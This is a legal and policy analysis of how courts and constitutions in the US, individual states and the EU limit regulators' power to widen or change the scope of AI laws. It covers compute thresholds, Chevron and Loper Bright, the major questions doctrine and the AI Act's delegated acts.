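A week before *Slaughter*, the Court passed up another chance to change the nondelegation doctrine. A 2020 law requires the use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that trap heat, to fall 85 percent by 2036. A Georgia company objected to the EPA's power under the law to allocate the remaining allowances. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's method in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without explanation, as Clark (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes the petition as a chance to modify or replace the intelligible principle test. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. But accepting one takes only four votes, so either the three dissenters of 2025 did not all want this case or they evidently could not find a fourth vote.

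### Three clauses for an AI law

The present test and Gorsuch's would treat some AI clauses very differently. The table assumes each clause is part of a statute that imposes safety duties on developers and includes a general statement of purpose but no further guidance on scope.

| Clause | Present test | Gorsuch's test in *Gundy* |
|---|---|---|
| "Update the compute threshold" | Probably valid | Doubtful |
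| "Define frontier model to protect public safety" | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
| "Regulate such AI as the agency finds dangerous" | Uncertain | Almost certainly invalid |

The first clause gives the agency no criterion, which was the problem in *Panama Refining*. A court today would probably look for one in the statement of purpose. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophic accidents, the agency has to choose a number that serves it and can't replace compute with another measure. Gorsuch might accept the number as a detail, but Congress would not have said which facts justify changing it.

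Congress could fix this with a longer clause, telling the agency to set the threshold between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, at the level above which it finds that models can materially help someone build a biological weapon. Congress would then have chosen the danger, the measure and the limits, and left the agency to find a fact. That fact would be hard to establish, since compute is a poor guide to capability, but the scientific difficulty would not create a constitutional problem.

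The clause on public safety resembles the one in *Whitman*, and the word "frontier" implies that the agency can cover only advanced models. The wording also leaves the agency to decide which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable. Gorsuch would probably call those policy choices, but the present Court allows agencies to make some of them.

The third clause has no boundary except the agency's own view of danger, and "regulate" could mean anything from requiring a reporting form to imposing a ban. Businesses throughout the economy use AI, so *Whitman* requires substantial guidance. Even so, a court might uphold the clause. The federal workplace safety statute covers most of the private economy and authorizes standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. A divided federal appeals court upheld that power in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review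 the decision in 2024 over Justice Thomas's dissent. That statute does limit the agency to employment, and an AI law could add a comparable limit by naming the kinds of harm it covers.

The FRONTIER Act's standard for setting thresholds is much more specific than any of these clauses. It should easily satisfy the current test, and would still do so if the Under Secretary could lower the thresholds as well as raise them. The sponsors' decision to allow only increases is therefore a political choice rather than a constitutional requirement.

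### Private auditors and private benchmarks

A separate line of cases limits what government can hand to private bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their miners set wages and hours for the whole industry, objecting that companies could regulate their own competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in 1940 because the commission made the final decision.

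The FCC also relies on a private nonprofit company to project the fund's costs. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* complained that the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan held it was enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". Justice Jackson, who joined the opinion, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

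It is less clear how much control the government needs over private enforcement. Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because it could investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's prior approval. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers, partly because officials could review a penalty afterwards and the FTC could write rules to tighten its control. Petitions to the Supreme Court in both cases were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

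Private auditors of AI companies, such as the FRONTIER Act's licensed organizations, should be safe under this doctrine if they inspect a developer and report to the government. A law that let an auditor fine a developer, or order it to withdraw a model, would be open to the Fifth Circuit's objection. Congress could avoid that objection by requiring a federal official to approve any penalty before it took effect, though this would slow enforcement somewhat. Congress should also keep a developer's competitors from controlling its auditor, since the Court treated that kind of conflict of interest as a violation of due process in *Carter Coal*.

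A private body could end up deciding a law's scope. Suppose a statute covers any model that scores above 150 on an index maintained by a research group. If the group later revises the index, different models will pass 150, and no public official will have approved the change. A safer statute would name one version of the index and require the agency to adopt any later version by rule. Under *Consumers' Research*, the agency could adopt each new version without much scrutiny and still satisfy the doctrine.

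Congress could also create its own corporation to set AI standards, but courts could treat it as part of the government even if Congress called it private. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government chose most of its board. Congress would probably have to give a similar AI corporation an intelligible principle to follow, just as it must for an agency.

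### State laws answer to state constitutions

The federal doctrine limits Congress. In *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), the Supreme Court largely left each state to decide how to divide power among its own branches. A challenge to how California, New York or Illinois delegates power over AI would therefore depend mostly on that state's constitution.

California's courts require the legislature to decide the truly fundamental issues and to provide a way to ensure that others carry out its policy properly. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court approved a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to firefighters' pay in Los Angeles. Alhambra would have had no control over the Los Angeles rate. But Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters and so had good reason not to set the rate too high, which the court accepted as a safeguard.

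SB 1047 would probably have passed this test, because the legislature left only the compute numbers to the agency and required a board to approve each change. So California's constitution probably did not require legislators to drop the Attorney General's updating power from SB 53. *Kugler* might also let California adopt whatever threshold federal law uses, although the safeguard would be weaker. A federal official who wanted to release companies from regulation would have no reason to protect California's policy.

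New York's courts look more closely at what an agency does with a broad grant. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a public health council had issued under a general power over public health. The court gave four reasons. The council had weighed health against economic and social concerns on its own, and had written a whole policy without legislative guidance instead of filling in details. The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. The council had needed no special expertise to write the rules. In 2014, the court used a similar analysis to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

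The RAISE Act's regulator would have trouble under *Boreali* if it used its general rulemaking power to cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the legislature chose that threshold itself. Rules on how developers should count training compute would be safer, because they are closer to filling in a detail and need technical expertise.

Illinois has a test that deals with scope directly. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the state's supreme court required the legislature to identify the people and activities that an agency may regulate, the harm it should prevent and the general means it may use. Letting an agency move SB 315's compute threshold within a stated range could meet those requirements. Letting it regulate whatever AI it finds dangerous would probably fail, because the legislature would not have identified who might be covered or what the agency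 could do to them.

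## How do American courts treat an agency's claim to wider scope?

The Constitution limits what Congress may give an agency, but most lawsuits over scope are about whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. They now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they look for clear wording before accepting a claim to power of great economic or political significance. Congress can still give an AI regulator wide discretion over its scope, but the regulator can rarely rely on a vague phrase to establish that discretion.

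### Deference under *Chevron*

The old approach came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute about what the Clean Air Act covered. The Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in some areas. In 1981, the EPA adopted a definition that treated a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the definition.

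The Court used a two-step test, which Craig (2025) quotes in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. At step one, a court asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency at step two, even one it would not have chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists the assumptions behind the test, which were that Congress left ambiguities for agencies to resolve and that agencies had more expertise than courts and were more accountable to voters.

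For years it was unclear whether courts should also defer when an agency interpreted the limits of its own authority. The Supreme Court settled this in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). A federal statute requires local governments to act on applications for wireless towers and antennas "within a reasonable period of time". The FCC read that to mean 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for other applications. Two Texas cities argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret the provision, and that a court should decide that point without deferring to the agency. The Court ruled for the FCC, largely because questions about an agency's jurisdiction are hard to separate from ordinary questions of interpretation, as Barnett and Walker (2017) explain in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*.

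Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Kennedy and Alito. He reasoned that courts deferred to an agency's reading of a provision only because Congress had given the agency the power to interpret it. Before deferring, a court therefore had to decide for itself whether Congress had given that power, because otherwise the agency would judge its own claim to authority.

Under *City of Arlington*, if a statute covered "advanced AI systems" without defining them, an AI regulator could have chosen any reasonable definition and later replaced it with another.

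To measure how much deference helped agencies, Barnett and Walker examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and 38.5 percent when it gave the agency's view no weight. They won 56 percent under a weaker standard named after *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which gives an agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning and consistency justify. Almost all of the *Chevron* advantage came at step two, where agencies won 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent at step one.

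Of the interpretations in the study, 105 concerned the agency's own regulatory authority. Agencies won 70.5 percent of these when courts applied *Chevron* and 44.4 percent when they did not, though the second figure rests on only 27 interpretations. Judges had some choice about when to apply *Chevron* and may have applied it more readily when they already agreed with the agency, so the doctrine probably explains only part of the gap.

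### What *Loper Bright* ended and what it kept

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by 6 votes to 3 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He concluded that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that courts must find it.

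This makes it harder for an agency to change its scope by reinterpreting its statute. A fixed meaning can still cover new things, as a law on vehicles covers cars designed after it passed. But an agency can no longer switch from one reasonable reading to another just because the technology has changed; it has to persuade a court that the new reading was correct all along.

The best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) lists three such situations that the majority identified. Congress may expressly tell an agency to define a term, tell it to fill in the details of a program, or use a flexible phrase such as "appropriate and necessary". In these cases, a court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of its authority and reasoned properly.

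*Loper Bright* also kept *Skidmore*, so an agency's view can still carry some weight, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it since. That rarely helps an agency redraw its scope. In Barnett and Walker's study, agencies that had replaced an earlier reading won 3 of 14 cases under *Skidmore*, while those with a long-standing reading won about two-thirds.

A designation of one company may fare better in court if it depends mainly on facts. In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld an agency's decision on whether a railroad that burned coal was a coal "producer" under a federal statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the *Loper Bright* majority explained this case and a similar one on the grounds that Congress had left the decision to the agency and that applying the term was closely tied to finding facts. An AI statute could likewise direct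 the regulator to determine whether a particular developer meets a stated test.

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan warned that courts would now "play a commanding role" in answering questions such as what rules will constrain AI's development. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably overstates the effect. An agency can still define a term when Congress expressly tells it to. Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to define the conditions for reporting, and a statute modeled on it would give the department much the same freedom as before *Loper Bright*.

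The Institute is right about a well-drafted future statute. But Congress has not passed one for frontier models, so an agency that tried to regulate them today would have to rely on an older law written for something else. Kagan's warning seems accurate in that situation.

The majority objected to *Chevron* partly because it let agencies change their readings, which made the law hard to rely on. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, who found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*. AI policy could be less stable, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in his first month back in office. Still, the study weakens the argument that an agency with discretion over its scope will keep changing it.

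### The electric motor rule under both approaches

Manufacturers challenged the Department of Energy's 2010 rule on "small electric motors" for covering motors above 1 horsepower. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a court could decide that challenge differently today.

Under *Chevron*, the court first found that the statute's definition of the term did not settle whether motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were included. It then found the department's reading reasonable and upheld the rule, without having to decide whether the manufacturers had a better reading.

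If the department first issued the same rule today, a court would start by asking whether Congress had given it the power to define the term. The statute tells the department to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for small electric motors, but does not expressly tell it to define them. The department could argue that a power to set standards implies a power to decide which motors they apply to. The Institute expects that argument to succeed less often than the *Chevron* argument did. If the argument failed, the court would choose the better of the two readings instead of accepting the department's because it was reasonable. The department might still win.

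The rule itself is probably safe, because *Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, and courts need a special reason to overturn them.

Courts would apply the same analysis if an AI regulator read compute "used to train" a model to include compute used to generate artificial training text. Under *Chevron*, the regulator would have had to show only that its reading was reasonable, but now it would have to convince a judge that its reading was the best one. If Congress had told the regulator to define how developers count training compute, a reasonable definition would be enough.

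### Major questions

Courts are even more skeptical when an agency claims a very large power. *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) is the classic example. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration decided that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were "devices" for delivering it, which would have let the agency regulate tobacco. The statutory definitions were broad enough to make this plausible. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by 5 votes to 4. The agency had denied for decades that it had this power, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. The majority did not believe that Congress would have given the agency power over such an important industry in such an obscure way.

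Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. The statute covered cigarettes and several other products, and let the agency add more tobacco products by rule. The FDA added e-cigarettes this way in 2016.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had read "system" to include shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources across the grid. The Court held 6–3 that the EPA needed clear authorization from Congress for such a power. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen broad wording because it knew that a rigid statute would become obsolete. The majority did not accept this argument, which drafters of AI laws often make too.

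In February 2026, the Court divided over the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A 1977 emergency powers statute lets the President "regulate" imports in response to a foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and repeatedly raised, lowered and suspended them. No earlier President had used the statute for tariffs. The Court held 6–3 that it does not authorize them. All six justices in the majority agreed that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, but only three relied on the doctrine.

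| Justices | Does the statute authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the statute is not clear enough |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it, because ordinary interpretation gives the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The statute is clear enough, and the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes |

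The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that Roberts's discussion of the major questions doctrine is not binding precedent. The earlier cases remain binding. All six Justices in the *West Virginia* majority still accepted the doctrine in some form, so an AI regulator should expect to face it in an ordinary domestic case.

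Justices Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's power by requiring a statute to authorize the agency's action clearly. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute naturally in context, and worries that Gorsuch's version could lead judges to adopt a worse reading of the statute. The difference could matter for a clause that lets an agency "update the definition of a frontier model". On Barrett's approach, a court could consider that Congress wrote the clause because the technology changes quickly. On Gorsuch's, any serious doubt about how far the clause extends would probably count against the agency.

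Calling an AI law a national security measure might not avoid the major questions doctrine. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes. He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because the peacetime power to impose them belongs to Congress alone. He left more room for an exception for other powers that affect foreign affairs. Export controls on AI models might qualify, but a domestic licensing system would be a harder case.

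The Court has not set a dollar figure for what counts as major. Roberts compared the trillions of dollars at stake in the tariff case with $430 billion in the student loan case and "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia*. A rule that made a few developers file reports would probably cost far too little to qualify on economic grounds, but one that required a license before a company could release a model might well qualify. The statute an agency relies on matters too. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and a court might have been suspicious if an agency had used the same statute to license models.

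### Laboratory tests after *Loper Bright*

A federal court in Texas applied the new approach to a claim of wider scope in March 2025. The case concerned laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Examples from the Congressional Research Service include genomic tests for cancer and most screening tests for newborns. The FDA had long maintained that these tests were medical devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce its device requirements against them. In May 2024, it issued a rule to apply those requirements in stages, and laboratories and pathologists sued.

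Papagiannopoulos reports in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the court vacated the rule. The statute defines a device as an instrument, apparatus or similar "article". The judge read "article" to mean a physical product, and considered a laboratory test a service that professionals perform. Congress had also passed a separate law on laboratories in 1988, administered by a different agency. The government did not appeal, and the FDA withdrew the rule in September 2025.

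The FDA had a serious argument for wider scope, because the tests had become more complex and patients relied on them for important decisions. Under *Chevron*, the agency might have persuaded a court that "device" was ambiguous. But the judge thought the statute was clear, so the rule could have failed at *Chevron*'s first step even before 2024.

For AI, the case shows that a regulator's scope can depend on the noun a legislature chooses. If a law covers companies that train models, a regulator may be unable to reach a company that builds a dangerous service on a model someone else trained. Changing the compute threshold would not help. Years of restraint can also count against an agency, as in the tobacco and tariff cases. A regulator that tells companies for a decade that the law does not cover them will find it hard to claim later that it does, unless the statute expressly lets it extend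 coverage.

### How often agencies win now

Craig studied federal decisions from the six months after *Loper Bright* and found that lower courts invalidated new rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Regulators usually need a rule to change their scope, so the figure for rules is more relevant here. But Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*, and the most controversial rules often reach the courts first.

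Goodwin and Holm of the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favors regulation, cover a longer period. They found 91 lower-court cases in the first 14 months that engaged seriously with the new approach.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
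| The statute was unclear, and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm compare the 57 percent win rate with rates above 70 percent under *Chevron*. A better comparison is Barnett and Walker's 71 percent rate for all interpretations, which makes the drop about 14 points. Their 77.4 percent rate covers only interpretations to which a court applied *Chevron*. The comparison is still rough, because the two studies cover different courts and Goodwin and Holm's sample of 91 cases is small.

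When a court finds that Congress gave an agency discretion, the agency still wins almost as often as agencies did at *Chevron*'s second step. But courts found such discretion in only a fifth of the recent cases, whereas they reached step two in perhaps half of the interpretations in the older study. The 89 percent figure may also exaggerate the value of discretionary wording, because judges can find discretion when they already favor the agency and call the statute clear when they don't.

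People who accept the decline disagree about whether it is a problem. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the decline as what *Loper Bright* was meant to achieve, with judges correcting agencies that had gone beyond their statutes. Government lawyers see less change. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports a Justice Department lawyer's view that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' interpretations. Another department lawyer, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent".

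These figures omit rules that agencies decide not to write. The Institute for Law & AI expects agencies to regulate more cautiously now that they cannot count on deference. If they drop their boldest claims to authority, their win rate could recover even as their scope shrinks.

*Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts read state statutes, including state AI laws. Craig found that state courts' reactions to the decision depended heavily on their own traditions. Hawaii's supreme court condemned it, while courts in states that had never deferred to agencies, or had already stopped, tended to approve of it. The same vague phrase in two state AI laws could therefore give one regulator more room to widen its scope than the other.

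### Drafting for a change of scope

Suppose a federal law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator later wants to change who is covered. The law might have no provision for changes. It might give the regulator only a general power to make rules, in which case the regulator could argue that Congress implied a power over scope. Or it might expressly authorize the change. The table gives the likely result in each case.

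| Change | Silence | Implied power | Express power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute number | Fails | Probably fails, because Congress chose the number | Survives within the stated limits |
| New measure | Fails | Probably fails | Survives if the clause covers measures as well as numbers |
| New category of use | Fails | Doubtful | Survives if the use meets the statute's criteria |
| Designation of a developer below the threshold | Fails | Probably fails | Survives if the facts support it |
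| New reading of a vague term | Survives only if it is the best reading | Usually the same, unless the court finds discretion | Survives if it is reasonable |
| Exemption for a covered developer | Fails, though the regulator may choose not to enforce | Doubtful | Survives within the statute's criteria |

An implied power is most useful when Congress has left a term undefined. Even then, a general power to make rules may not be enough. A panelist quoted by Thomson Reuters argued that courts will defer to an agency only if the statute granting the power also gives the agency some discretion. Congress could give the regulator that discretion by letting it define a term "as it finds appropriate".

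A statute can also create a need for updates without saying who should make them. The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical federal law that uses the performance test from the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047. Each year, someone would have to work out how much compute it takes to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the law did not expressly give an agency that job, developers could challenge every number the agency published.

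The verb a statute uses to grant a power also matters. In the student loan case, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" rules allowed only modest adjustments. The Center for AI Policy's model act would let an administrator "update or modify" its technical thresholds. A developer could argue that this wording allows the agency to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 5×10^25 FLOP but not to 10^24. Congress could avoid the argument by authorizing the agency to set the threshold at any level within a stated range.

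An express power can still fail if it is too narrow. Suppose Congress lets a regulator adjust the compute threshold, and a new training method then produces dangerous models with 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the threshold that far would also cover many harmless models, and only a different measure could separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Because Congress gave the regulator power only over the threshold, a court would probably infer that it had kept the choice of measure for itself. The Institute warns that such an authorization may be too inflexible after *Loper Bright*.

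A court might reject a change of scope even when the agency's power is much broader. The Institute describes a licensing law that lets an agency define the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new and economically important kind of system. A skeptical court might treat the change as a major question and find the authorization insufficiently clear, although the wording seems broad enough.

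The safest clause would therefore explicitly let the regulator replace the measure. It could allow the regulator to replace or supplement training compute with benchmark performance, the compute used to run a model, or company spending if it finds that training compute no longer identifies the models that pose a specified danger. It could also state that Congress expects such a change to extend the law to developers it did not previously cover. That statement would answer the objection that Congress never considered such an expansion, and the required finding would help supply an intelligible principle.

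Congress should also plan for the regulator to lose in court. The final version of SB 1047 kept its original thresholds in force until the agency adopted new ones. A federal law could similarly restore the previous definition if a court strikes down its replacement. Otherwise, a failed attempt to widen the law could leave it covering nobody.

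## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom divide the power to set scope?

In the United States, a company that objects to an agency widening its scope usually sues the agency. EU and British law give politicians more control over scope. The European Commission can change parts of some EU laws itself, but either of the EU's two legislative bodies can block the change before it takes effect. In British financial regulation, a government department decides what the regulator covers, and Parliament must approve any expansion. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator advises on thresholds, a minister sets them, and the regulator then decides which companies meet them.

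### What EU legislators must decide themselves

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements" by adopting delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements.

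The treaty does not define "essential", but the EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2012 case about border surveillance. The Council had used a delegated power to write rules on how border guards could intercept ships at sea and where they could take the people on board. Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously affect fundamental rights. By that test, a compute threshold looks non-essential once legislators have decided what kind of model worries them. Regulating companies by their research spending instead would probably be an essential change, because it would mean choosing a new group to regulate.

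An older limit applies when the EU gives power to a body outside the Commission. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged charges under a scheme that subsidized imported scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private bodies to run the scheme. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not discretion so wide that the recipient would be making economic policy.

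Lawyers long read *Meroni* as a serious obstacle to giving EU agencies much discretion. The Court loosened the limit in 2014, in a case about short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. A 2012 regulation let the EU's securities agency ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the regulation confined it tightly. The agency could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that had cross-border effects and that national regulators had not dealt with adequately, and it had to review any ban at least every three months.

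*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, because the AI Act treats the office as part of the Commission. That could change if the EU creates a separate agency, and the Act requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on whether one is needed. Under the short-selling ruling, a new agency could probably decide whether a particular model meets detailed criteria, but a general power to redefine which models the law covers would be more vulnerable to challenge.

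### How the AI Act lets the Commission change scope

The AI Act regulates certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and separately regulates general-purpose models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the Commission's powers over both.

An annex to the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use if it falls within one of these areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider 11 factors, such as how much people depend on the system's result and how easily someone could reverse it. The list already includes triage of emergency patients, so the Commission could probably add triage for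 ordinary medical appointments. It probably could not add companion chatbots, however strong the evidence of harm, because they do not fit any of the eight areas. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection.

Article 6 exempts some systems whose use is on the list. To qualify, a system must not pose a significant risk and must meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can never qualify. The provider makes the initial judgment, records its reasons and registers the system.

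The Commission can adjust the four conditions by delegated act. It may add or modify conditions, which can exempt more systems, if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the law covers harmless systems, but it must tighten the law by deleting a condition if there is similar evidence that the condition endangers the public. This is almost the reverse of the raise-only power in the FRONTIER Act.

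Among general-purpose models, the heaviest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, and can argue that the model is an exception.

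Because the threshold only creates a presumption, changing it has less effect than changing an American threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, for example, a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered automatically. The heavier duties would still apply if the model performed as well as the most advanced ones.

Article 51(3) says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can raise or lower them and add benchmarks and other indicators, though the text does not clearly let it stop using compute as a criterion altogether. That standard gives the Commission a straightforward reason to raise the threshold as leading models advance, which the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic-risk standard does not.

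The Commission can also designate a single model under Article 52, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users, and the Commission can update them by delegated act. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

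The Commission could designate a capable model that falls just under the threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably does, without lowering the threshold for every other developer. The company could then challenge the decision in court. The Commission has already used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. It designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in September 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision ten months later.

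### The veto and the reviews

Article 97 sets the political checks. Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either stops the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force stay valid. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

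This is step 4 on the scale of discretion, where the regulator's decision takes effect unless the legislature objects. The legislature's check is stronger in the EU than in the United States because either Parliament or the Council can stop a change alone, without passing a law. Objecting is still difficult because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, and the Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

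A dispute about green investment shows how hard it can be to block a delegated act. EU law defines which economic activities investors may call sustainable, and in 2022 the Commission used such an act to add some gas and nuclear power. An objection in Parliament needed 353 votes but received 278, with 328 against, so the act took effect. Austria sued, arguing among other things that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but the General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. The Commission had changed the scope of a politically sensitive category without needing a majority in Parliament or the Council.

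Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, which only Parliament and the Council can add. The annual review does not cover the compute threshold, although that is probably the part of the Act that goes out of date fastest. The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary", but it has no deadline for deciding whether a change is needed.

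### What the Commission has done, and what legislators changed in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers yet. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the Commission's guide to the Act, still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP on July 27, 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

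The Commission has had little reason to act on high-risk uses, because the rules for them do not apply yet. It has a stronger reason to change the compute threshold. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, and one forecast is for more than 100 by the end of 2028. Providers of the older and weaker models can argue that theirs are exceptions, but a higher threshold would save them and the Commission the time each argument takes.

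EU governments can sue the Commission to force a late delegated act, but this works best when the law sets a deadline. A 2012 law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to define which chemicals disrupt hormones by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

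Meanwhile, the legislators changed the Act's scope themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, made several changes:

- It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, including systems not designed for this if they lack adequate safeguards.
- It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or better performance does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
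- It removed AI in machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the separate law on machines.
- It required the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties need not apply.
- It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

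Legislators had to enact the ban because the Commission cannot add to the list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the ninth prohibition.

The regulation also removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, which are binding measures that set uniform conditions for applying a law. One had let the Commission give general validity across the EU to codes of practice for general-purpose models. These powers concerned how companies comply, so removing them does not change who is covered. The new power over overlapping product laws also changes duties more than scope, but it has a deadline, unlike the power over the compute threshold.

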